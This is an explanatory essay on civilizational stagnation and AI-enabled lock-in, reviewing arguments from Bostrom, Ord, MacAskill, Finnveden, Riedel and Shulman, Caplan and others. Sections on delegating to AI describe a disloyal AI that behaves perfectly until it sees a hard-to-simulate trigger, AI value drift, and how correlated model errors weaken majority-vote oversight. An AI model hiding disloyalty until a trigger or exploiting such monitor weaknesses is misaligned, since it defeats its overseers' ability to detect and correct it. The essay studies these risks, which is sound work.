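# Civilizational stagnation as a possible outcome of advanced AI

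## What stagnation means and how it differs from destruction

Civilizational stagnation is a possible outcome of advanced artificial intelligence in which humanity survives, perhaps in comfort, but can no longer change how it lives. One hypothetical example is a world of ten billion people a few centuries from now, reached without war or collapse. Machines do most of the work, nobody goes hungry and medicine has dealt with most diseases. One council governs everywhere and appoints its own successors, and its constitution has no amendment procedure. Schools, news services and AI assistants all teach the same account of history and morality, and a citizen who doubts it has nowhere to publish and nobody to vote for.

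Most people in a stagnant society may like living in it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that people under a future dictatorship would probably endorse their leader, because whoever designs the next generation of minds, artificial and perhaps human too, can choose its preferences. A regime that knew its citizens would never rebel would not need to watch them. So contentment is poor evidence that a society could still change course. A stagnant society of this kind lacks contestability, meaning a realistic way for challengers to change who rules, what the rules are or what people believe.

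A freeze is a lasting state in which people can no longer change their rulers, institutions or ideas by the means that used to work. Stagnation is a broader term that covers both a freeze and a lasting halt in technology or knowledge. Such a halt can happen even in a society whose politics remain active.

### Where stagnation sits among existential risks

The classification that later writers have adapted comes from another philosopher, Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. An existential risk, in his definition, threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Much of his scheme hangs on technological maturity, the point at which a civilization's productivity and control over nature come close to the feasible maximum. He distinguishes four classes:

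- Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity. It may collapse and not recover, level off on a plateau, or go through collapse and recovery again and again.
- Flawed realization: humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". Either it never puts its technology to good use, or it does so briefly and then degenerates.
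- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later destroys them for good.

The council's world could fall under either permanent stagnation or flawed realization, depending on whether the council allows research to continue. If it blocks further invention, the case is a plateau, a form of permanent stagnation. Bostrom mentions this possibility, describing a stable global regime that stops technological change and uses surveillance and neurochemical manipulation to make its overthrow impossible. If the council lets research continue to technological maturity and nothing else changes, the same dictatorship becomes a candidate for flawed realization. Bostrom's "permanent stagnation" is therefore narrower than stagnation in the general sense. It depends only on technology, so it excludes a regime that reaches technological maturity without making any political concessions.

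Bostrom defines extinction and permanent stagnation in purely descriptive terms, but calling a future "dismally" flawed is a value judgment, because it means that the future realizes only a small part of the value it could have had. Somebody who thinks a safe, well-fed, unchanging world is about as good as things get will not see it as a catastrophe. Bostrom's best reply is that people do not yet know which futures are best and may not be able to imagine them, so there is great value in keeping the ability to recognize a mistake and steer away from it. He imagines a reliable genie who grants humanity any future it agrees on, and points out that humanity could still choose badly. Even a pleasant freeze would remove the chance to discover such a mistake and act on it. This argument seems right, but it supports keeping options open more strongly than it supports calling every comfortable freeze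 a disaster on the scale of extinction.

Bostrom regards permanent stagnation and flawed realization as comparable in seriousness to extinction, since each would blight all or nearly all future generations. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, sorts existential catastrophes by what remains afterwards: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilization stands but in a terrible form. He divides these dystopias by who wants them. A small group may impose the system on everyone else, people may be unable to coordinate to end a system nobody wants, or most people may mistakenly want it. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord described the imposed kind as "a world in chains". The contented subjects of the imagined council would be living in the mistaken kind, which is harder to recognize from inside.

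It follows that stagnation is not an alternative to existential catastrophe in the technical sense; a bad enough and lasting enough freeze is one. The contrast that holds up is with sudden destruction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the separation explicit: a severe disaster may leave recovery possible, while people could lose control of their future for good without any acute disaster. The paper writes the total risk as a sum:

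P(E) = p_cat × (1 − Q_cat) + P(E without the catastrophe)

E is the permanent loss, p_cat is the probability of a specified catastrophe, and 1 − Q_cat is the chance that this catastrophe ends in permanent loss. An analyst who studies only wars, pandemics and AI attacks estimates the first term, the risk of permanent loss through catastrophe, and implicitly sets the second, the risk of permanent loss without one, to zero. The two risks also affect each other, since dependence on AI-run institutions can weaken a society's defences against disaster, and a disaster can speed up the surrender of control to AI.

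Some forms of stagnation would be too mild to fit Bostrom's categories but would still matter a great deal. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) describes a hypothetical strong world government that cuts the risk of extinction by engineered disease from 1% to zero. The government also reduces cultural and moral diversity and increases authoritarian control, which lowers the value of civilization by 5% at all later times. Without the government, the expected value of the future is 99% of what it could be, compared with 95% with it. Under a rule of minimizing existential risk, the government is still the better choice, because a 5% loss is not "drastic". The percentages are invented, but the example shows why sorting futures into catastrophe and non-catastrophe is too coarse for studying stagnation.

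### Four things that can stop changing

MacAskill and Assadi treat power, values and institutional arrangements as separate things that could become effectively permanent. Adding Bostrom's concern with technology gives four such things: power (who rules), institutions (the rules and offices through which they rule), ideas (what people believe and value) and technology (what people can make and do). They often change together, but one can stop while another accelerates.

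Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a period of enormous AI-driven change could give regimes the means to entrench themselves for an extremely long time. If they are right, rapid invention is not evidence against political stagnation.

An institution can outlast many rulers without stagnating. The United States has had dozens of presidents under one constitution, and MacAskill notes that the liberal values in that document have lasted, in modified but recognizable form, for over 250 years. Over that period, Americans went from sailing ships to spacecraft. Few people would call this stagnation, because the constitution allows amendments.

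Ideas can stop changing even without a dictator to enforce them. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances largely because older generations die and younger ones replace them. MacAskill extends this idea to morality: if parents and companies could fix the values of the minds they create, they might preserve the norms of their day indefinitely, even in a society that still held elections. Something similar could happen in research, where AI might speed up results within existing theories and so, as *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) argues, make those theories harder to abandon.

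Finally, technology can halt or go backwards by political choice. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, Forethought, 2023) recounts how Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns during its long isolation, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The paper also points out that rulers who feared new discoveries would unsettle their values could stop philosophy, or technological progress as a whole, which makes the four less independent than they look.

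### Lock-in and persistent path-dependence

The start of a very long freeze is usually called lock-in, but different definitions of the term classify the same cases differently. For Ord, lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilization's future become "almost impossible to change". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reject this wording because it requires specifying who might make the change and what options they have. Suppose the council builds AI enforcers that could rewrite the constitution tomorrow but are designed never to want to. Change is possible in the sense that the enforcers have the power to make it, but in another sense it is impossible because they will never use that power.

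Their own definition is based on uncertainty instead of possibility. An important feature of the long-term future locks in at a certain time if there is notable uncertainty before then about how it will turn out in the long run, and far fewer outcomes have any real probability afterwards. The constitution therefore counts as locked in despite the enforcers, because an informed observer would predict that it will stand.

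Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives another reason to prefer probabilities. She considers the proposal that humanity's potential is the value of the best future still possible, and tests it on a global dictatorship that has about a 1% chance of falling before humans die out. The best future is still possible, so by that measure humanity has lost nothing, which hardly anyone would accept. Ord's "almost" softens his own definition, but it leaves open how close to impossible counts, and the answer has to be a probability.

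As its proponents admit, the uncertainty definition does not distinguish a ruler who rashly fixes a first guess about the good society from a thoughtful society that has reflected for centuries, remains open to argument and is unlikely to change its mind. Both futures are predictable, but only the rash ruler's society is a freeze, because the thoughtful one has kept ways to change. Human extinction is also a lock-in by this definition, and so might be the permanent protection of basic rights. A tyranny that holds power for forty years and then falls without lasting consequences is a freeze but not a lock-in.

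MacAskill considers this the best definition available but still finds the term "lock-in" awkward. It suggests a state that nobody can leave, whereas in the scenarios that worry him most, the people in power could leave and choose not to. Defining it as a state that persists does not work well either, because a society might swing between boom and bust forever without staying in one state. Or the United States, rather than China, might come to dominate the world after superintelligent AI arrives. Even if its system of government then changed beyond recognition, the original outcome would still have shaped everything that followed. He therefore prefers "persistent path-dependence", by which he means an effect that could easily have gone otherwise and that is expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's life. For his purposes, the effect must also predictably change how good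 the future is expected to be. Persistent path-dependence is a matter of degree, which fits the subject better than the idea of a sudden and final closure.

### Decades, centuries and millions of years

Writers on lock-in often mean very long periods. Holden Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, uses the word for rulers or ideologies that stay in place indefinitely, "plausibly for billions of years", and contrasts it with "dynamism", in which such things change over decades, centuries or millennia. By that standard, an empire that lasted a thousand years and then fell would count as dynamism, though the forty generations who lived under it might have considered it locked in.

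The exit rate, the yearly probability that a regime or other arrangement ends, makes these spans comparable. If the rate is a constant h, the chance of lasting n years is (1 − h)ⁿ.

| Exit rate per year | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | practically zero | practically zero |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
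| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | practically zero |
| 0.00007% | over 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 50% |

If 1% of surviving arrangements end each year, half are gone within 69 years. An even chance of lasting a century requires an annual rate near 0.7%, a millennium requires 0.07%, and a million years requires about 0.00007%. A regime can therefore be very durable by historical standards without being close to permanent. These rates also need to specify what is ending, because a council that overthrows another and keeps the constitution changes who holds power without ending the institutions.

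The yearly exit rate need not stay constant. MacAskill describes leaders who are secure for 10 years and use them to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. Seventeen of these doubling spells add up to more than a million years. If the leaders have a 95% chance of surviving each spell, they have about a 42% chance of surviving all seventeen. The exit rate would have to halve with every spell, and one failure to halve it would break the sequence, but the rate would not need to start as low as 0.00007%.

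Bostrom argues that the longer a plateau lasts, the more likely something is to break it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a society with a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will eventually enter one. Both arguments are correct, though they seem to conflict, and which matters more depends on how likely a freeze is to end each year. Suppose the world has a 0.1% chance each year of entering a freeze. It would spend about 9% of the long run frozen if freezes had a 1% chance of ending each year, but more than 99.9% if that chance were 0.00007%.

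No one living through the early years of a freeze could tell which of these rates applied. Greaves argues that soon after a global totalitarian takeover, an observer could not be certain that the regime would last, however permanent it looked. Historians could not estimate the rate from past regimes either. To show with 95% confidence that a constant exit rate is below 0.00007%, they would need more than four million years of combined experience without an exit. A hundred states, each observed for five thousand years, would provide half a million. The case for million-year freezes therefore has to rest on mechanisms that no past regime had, chiefly AI's claimed ability to preserve and enforce a fixed set of goals.

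## The view that AI could make institutions permanent

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the fullest argument that AI could make institutions permanent. The paper concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that once AGI exists, even if it is no smarter than people, a sufficiently powerful group could build an institution that pursues almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

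MacAskill illustrates the idea with a dominant power, meaning a state, coalition or organization with no serious military or economic rival anywhere. It wants to keep one constitution in force for good, and takes four steps:

1. It trains an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. It lets that AGI run the country, or builds every military and police robot to obey the constitution and to consult the AGI when the text is unclear.
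3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places.
4. It reloads the original from time to time, to check that the AIs doing the daily work still hold the goals they started with.

No past constitution had anything like the fourth step. American judges have to guess what Madison and Hamilton would have thought about a new case, and MacAskill compares reloading the AGI to summoning their ghosts and asking. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way, if each could inspect the other's AI well enough to confirm that it would enforce the terms. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that one country could use AI to make an irrevocable threat, such as a commitment to retaliate for a devastating attack even if retaliating would do the country great harm.

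Past regimes have fallen to invasion, the deaths of leaders, new technology and revolt. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think AGI could remove all of these dangers. Their argument depends on a regime being able to store its values accurately, find AI that will act on them, keep that AI from changing, and defend itself against everyone else.

### Storing values without loss

Writing preserves values incompletely. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about a technology they never imagined. A stored mind could answer such questions, whether it was a whole-brain emulation (a working computer copy of a particular human brain) or an AGI that had spent a long time questioning the institution's founders about difficult cases. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think either could preserve an instruction as loose as "make decisions democratically" and apply it to situations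 the founders never considered.

Keeping the file intact is the easier part. Computers store discrete digits, so a system can hold several copies of each one and correct any that disagree with the majority. In an online discussion of the paper, Finnveden calculated how many copies it would take to protect a petabyte (a million gigabytes) for a billion years. He assumed daily corrections and ordinary computer memory, in which each bit has a chance of about 1.5 in 100 billion of flipping on a given day. A bit with no spare copies would have a 0.4% chance of never flipping in that time. With three copies of each bit, the petabyte would still pick up about a million errors, but with five it would have a 99.99% chance of having none.

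Earthquakes and careless deletions can destroy all five copies at once, so he added backups at five sites. If each site has a 0.1% chance of losing its data on any day and staff restore lost data within a day, the chance that at least one site always has the data is 99.96%. Protecting one petabyte this way takes 25 petabytes of storage, which is cheap if the institution protects only a few crucial files, such as the minds of its decision-makers.

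The calculation assumes a civilization that can supply electricity and new hardware for a billion years. It also assumes that errors occur independently, which is reasonable for stray radiation hitting separate chips. Formation Research, a group that studies the risks of lock-in, accepts the storage claim but says nobody has worked on it explicitly since the paper appeared.

### Delegating to AI and preventing drift

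Institutions now act through people, who also want status, safety and an easy life. AGI workers might have no goals except the institution's, if their designers can solve the problem of alignment, which is how to make an AI system reliably pursue the goals its designers intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that nobody has solved this problem, but they argue that a dominant institution needs to solve only an easier version. Human-level AI would be enough for it, and because it has no competitors, it can use slow and expensive safety methods. Its founders may also accept an AI that shares their values only roughly, since the alternative is to hand power to successive generations of humans who share them less.

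The paper predicts that if alignment fails, misaligned AI will end up ruling the world. Doubting that alignment will succeed is therefore a reason to doubt that human institutions will become permanent, but not a reason to expect politics to carry on as usual.

An AI that is loyal at first may not stay loyal. Value drift is gradual, unintended change in the goals of a person, an institution or an AI system. Error correction protects a file against damage, but it doesn't prevent changes that an AI makes by reasoning correctly about new information. An AI has to learn in order to do its job, and if its goals are mixed up with its other knowledge, as human goals seem to be, learning may shift them. A system with the goal of protecting democracy might also act differently if its idea of democracy changed.

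The paper's main remedy is to give as little power as possible to minds that have been learning for a long time. The institution would often reset AIs doing routine work to a state that testers had examined thoroughly. For an important decision, it would start a fresh copy of the original AI and brief it. Research needs long experience, so the institution could not reset AI researchers as often, but copies that had spent less time on the subject could check each new design before anyone used it.

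Testers would also put copies of the working AIs through simulated crises to see whether they stayed loyal. But some situations are easy to recognize and hard to simulate. For example, nobody may be able to find the factors of a very large number, though anyone can check them. A disloyal AI could behave perfectly until it saw those factors. The authors suggest supervising an AI whenever such an input appears, or reading its internal computations to learn what it intends. They think it more likely than not that institutions willing to pay for it could eventually build AGI that is transparent enough.

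Drift is harder to define, because a mind that has learned something should change some of its opinions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would suspect drift if the original AI heard a fair summary of its successor's reasoning and was sure that the successor had crossed a line the original never wanted anyone to cross. They would also be suspicious if copies reached different conclusions after hearing the same arguments in a different order. If the institution could not settle such a case, it could choose a safe but inferior option and keep its AIs away from the troublesome idea in future.

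At the extreme, filtering out arguments that might exploit a flaw in an AI's reasoning would mean banning philosophy. When a reader asked Finnveden how any filter could catch every such argument, he replied, "By being unreasonably conservative." Most AIs would do narrow jobs, a few would work on engineering, and none would do anything that looked like ethics. He added that this seemed like a bad idea.

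### What shared errors do to a majority vote

Against random drift, the institution could put each question to several copies with slightly different experience and follow the majority. Suppose that each copy has a 1% chance of giving a corrupted answer. A majority of three fails only if at least two copies are wrong:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

A majority vote of five copies is wrong about 0.001% of the time. These figures hold only if the copies' errors are independent. If a tenth of each copy's errors come from a single cause that affects every copy at once, such as an argument that misleads them all, each copy is still wrong 1% of the time, but the vote fails at least 0.1% of the time, however many copies vote.

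| Copies voting | Independent errors | A tenth of errors shared | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.51% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.10% | 0.50% |
| 101 | practically zero | 0.10% | 0.50% |

Shared errors make a large difference over long periods. An institution might make one momentous decision a year, and a single wrong one would ruin it. If errors are independent, it has an even chance of lasting about 70,000 years with five copies and about two million years with seven. If a tenth of the errors are shared, that falls to about 690 years, and extra copies barely help.

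Today's language models share far more than a tenth of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten AI judges decide which of two answers was better, and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. They convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. The ten judges carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so even an unlimited number of such judges would carry less information than five independent ones. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives a similar limit, showing that the variance of the average vote never falls to zero if the correlation stays positive.

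Better models do not solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. On one set of 400 questions, the three were right 92% of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, but the errors had a correlation of 0.56 and the vote was right 93.3% of the time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer agree more in their errors.

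A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

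Hossain and colleagues got more independent evidence by mixing strong models with weaker ones. An institution devoted to one exact set of values would be less able to do this, because its voters would all be copies or close variants of one AI. Varying the voters' experience would help, though how much is unknown.

The experiments measured mistakes about facts and the quality of answers, not changes in goals, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recommend voting as a safeguard only against drift that is effectively random. Shared errors do not always threaten permanence. If every copy misreads the constitution in the same way from the first day, the institution will keep enforcing that misreading, so it will still be permanent, though not in the form its founders wanted. The threat to stability is a new situation that changes all the copies in the same way. An institution of near-identical AIs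 therefore seems less likely to drift slowly than to preserve a mistake or change all at once.

### Holding a dominant position

An institution whose members are all perfectly loyal could still be overthrown from outside. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that the institution at some point has uncontested military and economic dominance. It could then build loyal AIs that far outnumber all the humans and other AIs who might oppose it, which would make surveillance cheap. It might need only enough surveillance to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or leaving to settle space.

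Natural disasters are a smaller problem. The ones that could end human civilization would do it mainly by filling the sky with dust for a few years, and AIs with an energy source other than sunlight could wait for the dust to clear. The remaining threats are the eventual exhaustion of usable energy, physical events that nobody has predicted, and alien civilizations, which are probably billions of years away.

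This explains how a power without rivals could stay that way, but not how such a power would arise, and much of the argument's strength comes from assuming one. Finnveden agreed in the online discussion that competition between several powers could prevent lock-in. He still gave a non-trivial probability to one power becoming dominant, and to rivals agreeing on a joint institution or settling into a stable balance.

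### Hanson's objection that immortal things still change

The economist Robin Hanson disagrees that whatever is immortal will stay the same. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he writes that firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal, but their values often change a great deal. He adds that software is also immortal but "consistently rots". Programmers say a program rots when it gets harder to maintain and adapt as it ages. In an interview, *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025), Hanson argues that large programs inevitably rot and discusses whether languages and corporations do too.

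Hanson is right that something that cannot die can still change. The best reply is that firms and nations lack the mechanisms that are supposed to keep an AGI-run institution the same. A firm replaces all its staff every few decades, and nobody can consult its dead founders or restore it to its condition in 1950. Software rots largely because people keep modifying it and because the machines and programs around it change, but a copy saved thirty years ago is still the same, digit for digit. Hanson also doubts that AGIs will keep their values in a separate module that learning cannot touch. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose resets and tests for the case where learning could change an AGI's values.

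Restoring a mind from an old copy preserves its goal but not its competence to pursue that goal, because the copy knows nothing about the present. Formation Research suggests forced restarts as a way to break a lock-in, partly because the restarted AI's goals would no longer fit the state of the world. The institution could teach the restored mind about the present, but then the mind's goals might drift again. Otherwise, the institution would be taking advice from a mind that doesn't understand the current situation. A third option is to stop the world from changing.

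### Why complete stagnation makes permanence easier

If an institution halted technological, philosophical and social change, its AIs would have almost nothing new to learn. They would face few cases the founders had not considered, so they would seldom have to interpret old values in new conditions. For this reason, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are "especially confident" that a civilization could stay stable on Earth for millions of years if it did not mind giving up growth and invention. But a society that stops too early may never learn to leave Earth, which the Sun will make uninhabitable in a few billion years.

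They consider the arguments about storing information and preventing disruption solid. They are less sure about aligning AI and keeping it aligned. They know of no convincing objection to total stability there, but they cannot show that they have thought of every source of drift. Aliens, space travel and unknown physics make them less certain about periods of billions or trillions of years. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and they say the arguments support a probability of at least 20%.

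These judgments seem reasonable for a society that has stopped changing. The case is much weaker for a society that keeps its values fixed but continues to make discoveries, because its AIs have to keep learning and are subject to all the problems of drift and shared errors.

### Other routes to permanence

Some of the mechanisms that MacAskill describes, such as immortality, need no constitution. If Stalin in the 1950s could have uploaded his mind, or trained an AGI to imitate it closely, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman warn that copies of a human brain could come into conflict, since each would pursue its own happiness, and they expect purpose-built AI to be easier to control. Rulers who did not want to live forever could get a similar result by designing successors who shared their values.

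People might also make their own beliefs and desires permanent. A religious zealot could choose to stay certain of a doctrine whatever the evidence, and a party loyalist could make their loyalty irreversible to prove it. Such a choice can remove any motive to reverse it, as when someone chooses to want to obey a teacher and to keep wanting to. MacAskill expects social pressure to spread the practice beyond extremists. It would shape civilization mainly if the people who did it also held power for a very long time.

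Technological maturity would remove another source of upheaval, because no new weapon or medium of communication could weaken those in charge. Discoveries might slow well before then, as fewer remained to be made. Better forecasting would also help rulers avoid the kinds of mistakes that have led others to lose power.

The last mechanism is defense-dominance, in which holding territory is much easier than taking it. Several states could then keep what they have indefinitely, without any one power dominating the rest. Castles and trenches gave defenders this advantage until attackers found new methods, but MacAskill thinks that in space it might last. If nobody could conquer a settled star system, whoever claimed or bought the systems first could keep them, and the original division would influence everything afterwards, even if some owners later traded. He estimates that minutes or hours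 of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it, so the division could come early.

Defense-dominance in space is the most speculative of these mechanisms, because it depends on weapons that nobody has invented. It would also lock in less than the others. Secure borders would preserve who owns what, but the people inside them could still change their government, laws and beliefs.

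### How short-term power could become permanent

Rulers would not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a sequence in which 10 secure years allow a regime to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a similar process, in which a regime spreads the cost over time, learns to build more stable AI as it goes, and puts off deciding what to make permanent. The future may become fixed gradually rather than on a particular day.

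The point of no return could also come before the necessary technology exists. MacAskill thinks the American founders may have passed it. They will have done so if the United States is the first to build superintelligent AI and the institutions that follow enforce the liberal values in its constitution.

Leaders might take the first steps toward permanent institutions just to stay alive and in office. AGI could speed up invention and conflict so much that they would see many upheavals in a single lifetime, and they might respond by setting up surveillance systems and enforceable treaties. On this view, once they had paid for these, extending them much further might cost little.

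A regime that stops becoming more secure partway is far from permanent. Suppose it has a 5% chance of falling in each of its first three periods and becomes no more secure after that. Its chance of falling then stays at about 0.13% a year, which gives it an even chance of falling within the next 540 years. A regime on course for escape velocity can begin without the means to prevent drift and shared errors, but it still has to find them to become permanent.

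### From feasible to likely

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that very stable institutions will be feasible, not that anyone will build them. They allow that few people might want an institution that even its founders could not change later. They also allow that most people might reach similar moral views after enough thought, which would make early choices matter less. But they suspect that stability could come without much deliberate effort if technology matured, people stopped dying of old age, and AI could serve any goal equally well.

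Their main reason for expecting some kind of stability is that a society with a fixed yearly chance of entering a stable state will almost certainly enter one eventually. If the chance is 0.1% a year, the probability of having entered by year n is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63% after 1,000 years and 99.995% after 10,000. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument depends on the assumption that the yearly chance stays fixed. If it starts at 0.1% and halves every century, the total probability never rises above about 18%.

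The paper answers that if the chance of entering any stable state becomes permanently tiny, some stabilization has already taken place. That is true by its definition of lock-in. But what has stabilized may be an open society's protection against takeover, and a society that still has elections and free argument has not frozen. The argument therefore gives good grounds for expecting something to stabilize, but much weaker grounds for expecting a freeze.

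Karnofsky argues in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021) that open societies get many chances to turn to lock-in, while only a few years under a government that wants it could make it last indefinitely. This is true only if the government can master alignment and drift in that time. Karnofsky thinks technology could remove most of what has kept societies changing, including death, the turnover of generations, natural disasters and the limits on what governments can monitor. Even the wish for improvement might fade once there was little left to improve. He thinks competition between societies is the force most likely to survive, though he can imagine that ending too.

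Lock-in is one of the less developed parts of his argument that this may be the most important century in history, and he is "far from confident" in it. He also takes seriously the possibility that people will deliberately act to keep the future open.

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI disempowering humanity. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. The standard deviation, a more familiar measure of spread, would still be about four-fifths of what it is today, so he expects most of the uncertainty to outlast the century. The one-third estimate is his personal judgment and does not come from a model.

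This view rests partly on forecasts of AGI. MacAskill cites forecasts from the site Metaculus of a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100. The view also rests on his belief that people who can entrench themselves usually will, for which he cites religious and political purges from the Albigensian Crusade to the Khmer Rouge. The purges are good evidence that people want to entrench themselves but much weaker evidence that they succeed. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted 12 years.

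## The view that AI could keep a small group in power

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan concludes that totalitarianism could have lasted much longer than it did. He calls a government totalitarian if it tries to turn ordinary people into willing servants of their rulers, by terror if necessary. Such governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. The main ones all fell or softened within decades, but Hitler's regime ended because Germany lost a war, so its twelve years are poor evidence of how long it could have lasted in peace.

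### Succession and the outside world

Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and his generals wanted a more cautious foreign policy than he did. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their hold on power was very secure even while millions starved. Reform came in comparatively good times, under new leaders who were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth for total control. Caplan therefore identifies succession as the weak point, because a regime may change course or break when its leader dies or is replaced.

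A ruling party could promote only hard-liners, and Caplan thinks the Soviet leadership could have avoided collapse that way. But hard-liners become scarce because senior officials see more of the outside world than other people in a closed society. In the twentieth century they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and officials at the highest levels lost faith in their own system. A regime can shield its future leaders by cutting off contact with other countries, as North Korea and Communist Albania did. It then has no foreign ideas to borrow and falls behind, perhaps so far that its neighbours can remove it at little risk to themselves.

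A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma. Its officials would have no better society to compare it with and no rival to keep up with, so it could let its economy and science stagnate. Caplan thinks this would make it safer, because officials can follow the rule "avoid all change" more reliably than a rule against only dangerous changes. A world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would be nearly as stable unless one of them liberalized.

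Caplan sees a political danger in movement toward world government and a technological one in anything that would keep power from passing to leaders who would end the system. He doesn't think better surveillance would make totalitarian regimes last longer, even if it made no mistakes. After Stalin, the Soviet state kept a whole population afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The people who could end the system were sceptics inside the party who hid their doubts until they reached the top. Caplan worries about brain scans that could expose such sceptics, genetic selection or drugs that could make people docile, and medicine that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely.

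Caplan mentioned AI only in a footnote. Bostrom had suggested to him that a country might use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subjugate all the others. Caplan found this highly implausible because modern communications would spread the breakthrough before the country could realign world politics. He expected any world government to begin as a democracy, with some chance of decaying later.

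He also put numbers on the danger that a world totalitarian government will emerge within 1,000 years and then last for at least 1,000 more:

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Cheap genetic screening for personality, with parents free to decide | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
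| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

The political conditions change his estimate by a factor of 250, compared with about three for the rules on screening. The numbers don't fit his statement that a world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. If a single world state has a 25% chance of becoming a lasting tyranny, an overall risk of 5% allows at most a 20% chance that such a state ever appears. If its appearance were more likely than not, the overall risk would be above 12.5%. Perhaps Caplan meant a looser union whose members stay nominally independent, as in the European Union.

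His historical evidence is thin, as he admits, because the collapses in the Soviet bloc were so closely connected that they amount to one case. Contact with richer societies also threatens ordinary authoritarian governments much less, and these governments, which demand less of their subjects, have lasted well. A small group that wanted to rule for a very long time might do better to demand only obedience and not try to remake people.

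A world government would lack foreign enemies as well as foreign examples. Orwell thought that hostile states help one another keep up their ideological fervour. In a reader comment on Caplan's summary of the chapter on Econlib (2005), Herb Kahler added that a would-be world despot could not use an external enemy as an excuse for extraordinary powers. Both points suggest that a regime could lose something by having no rivals, though neither refutes Caplan's argument.

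### Invasion and foreign influence

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think AGI could remove four dangers: foreign intervention, ageing and death, technological or social changes that favour new values, and internal rebellion. They don't claim the list is complete, and AI would affect the four to very different degrees.

Foreign intervention includes conquest, as when the Spanish and their native allies invaded the Aztec empire when it was about a century old, and the quieter demoralization that Caplan describes. AI could give one state a decisive lead over the rest. In an analysis of stable totalitarianism, the career advice organization 80,000 Hours suggests that such a state might not need to fight, because threats could be enough to make its rivals hand over critical systems. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that a world government has not been technically feasible for very long, so its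 absence so far is little evidence of how likely one is.

But AI protects a regime from foreign countries only if they have much less of it. When both sides have similar AI, it strengthens attackers and defenders alike, and it doesn't stop officials from noticing that another country is better to live in. No country is close to economic dominance today. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, none accounts for more than a quarter of the world's GDP.

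### Ageing and death

AI might speed up medical research enough to stop people ageing, or provide a successor that never ages. How much this would help a regime depends on how often ageing removes its rulers. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman compare Caplan's emphasis on succession with an analysis by the futures researcher Anders Sandberg, who estimated that the average dictator stays in power for roughly 12 years and would stay only about four years longer without ageing. Most dictators lose power for other reasons, and the risk is highest at the start, when they still have many enemies.

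A gain of four years is tiny compared with lasting stagnation. If the yearly risk of losing power were constant, an average rule of 16 years would mean a risk of about 6% a year, and a dictator who didn't age would have less than a 0.2% chance of lasting a century.

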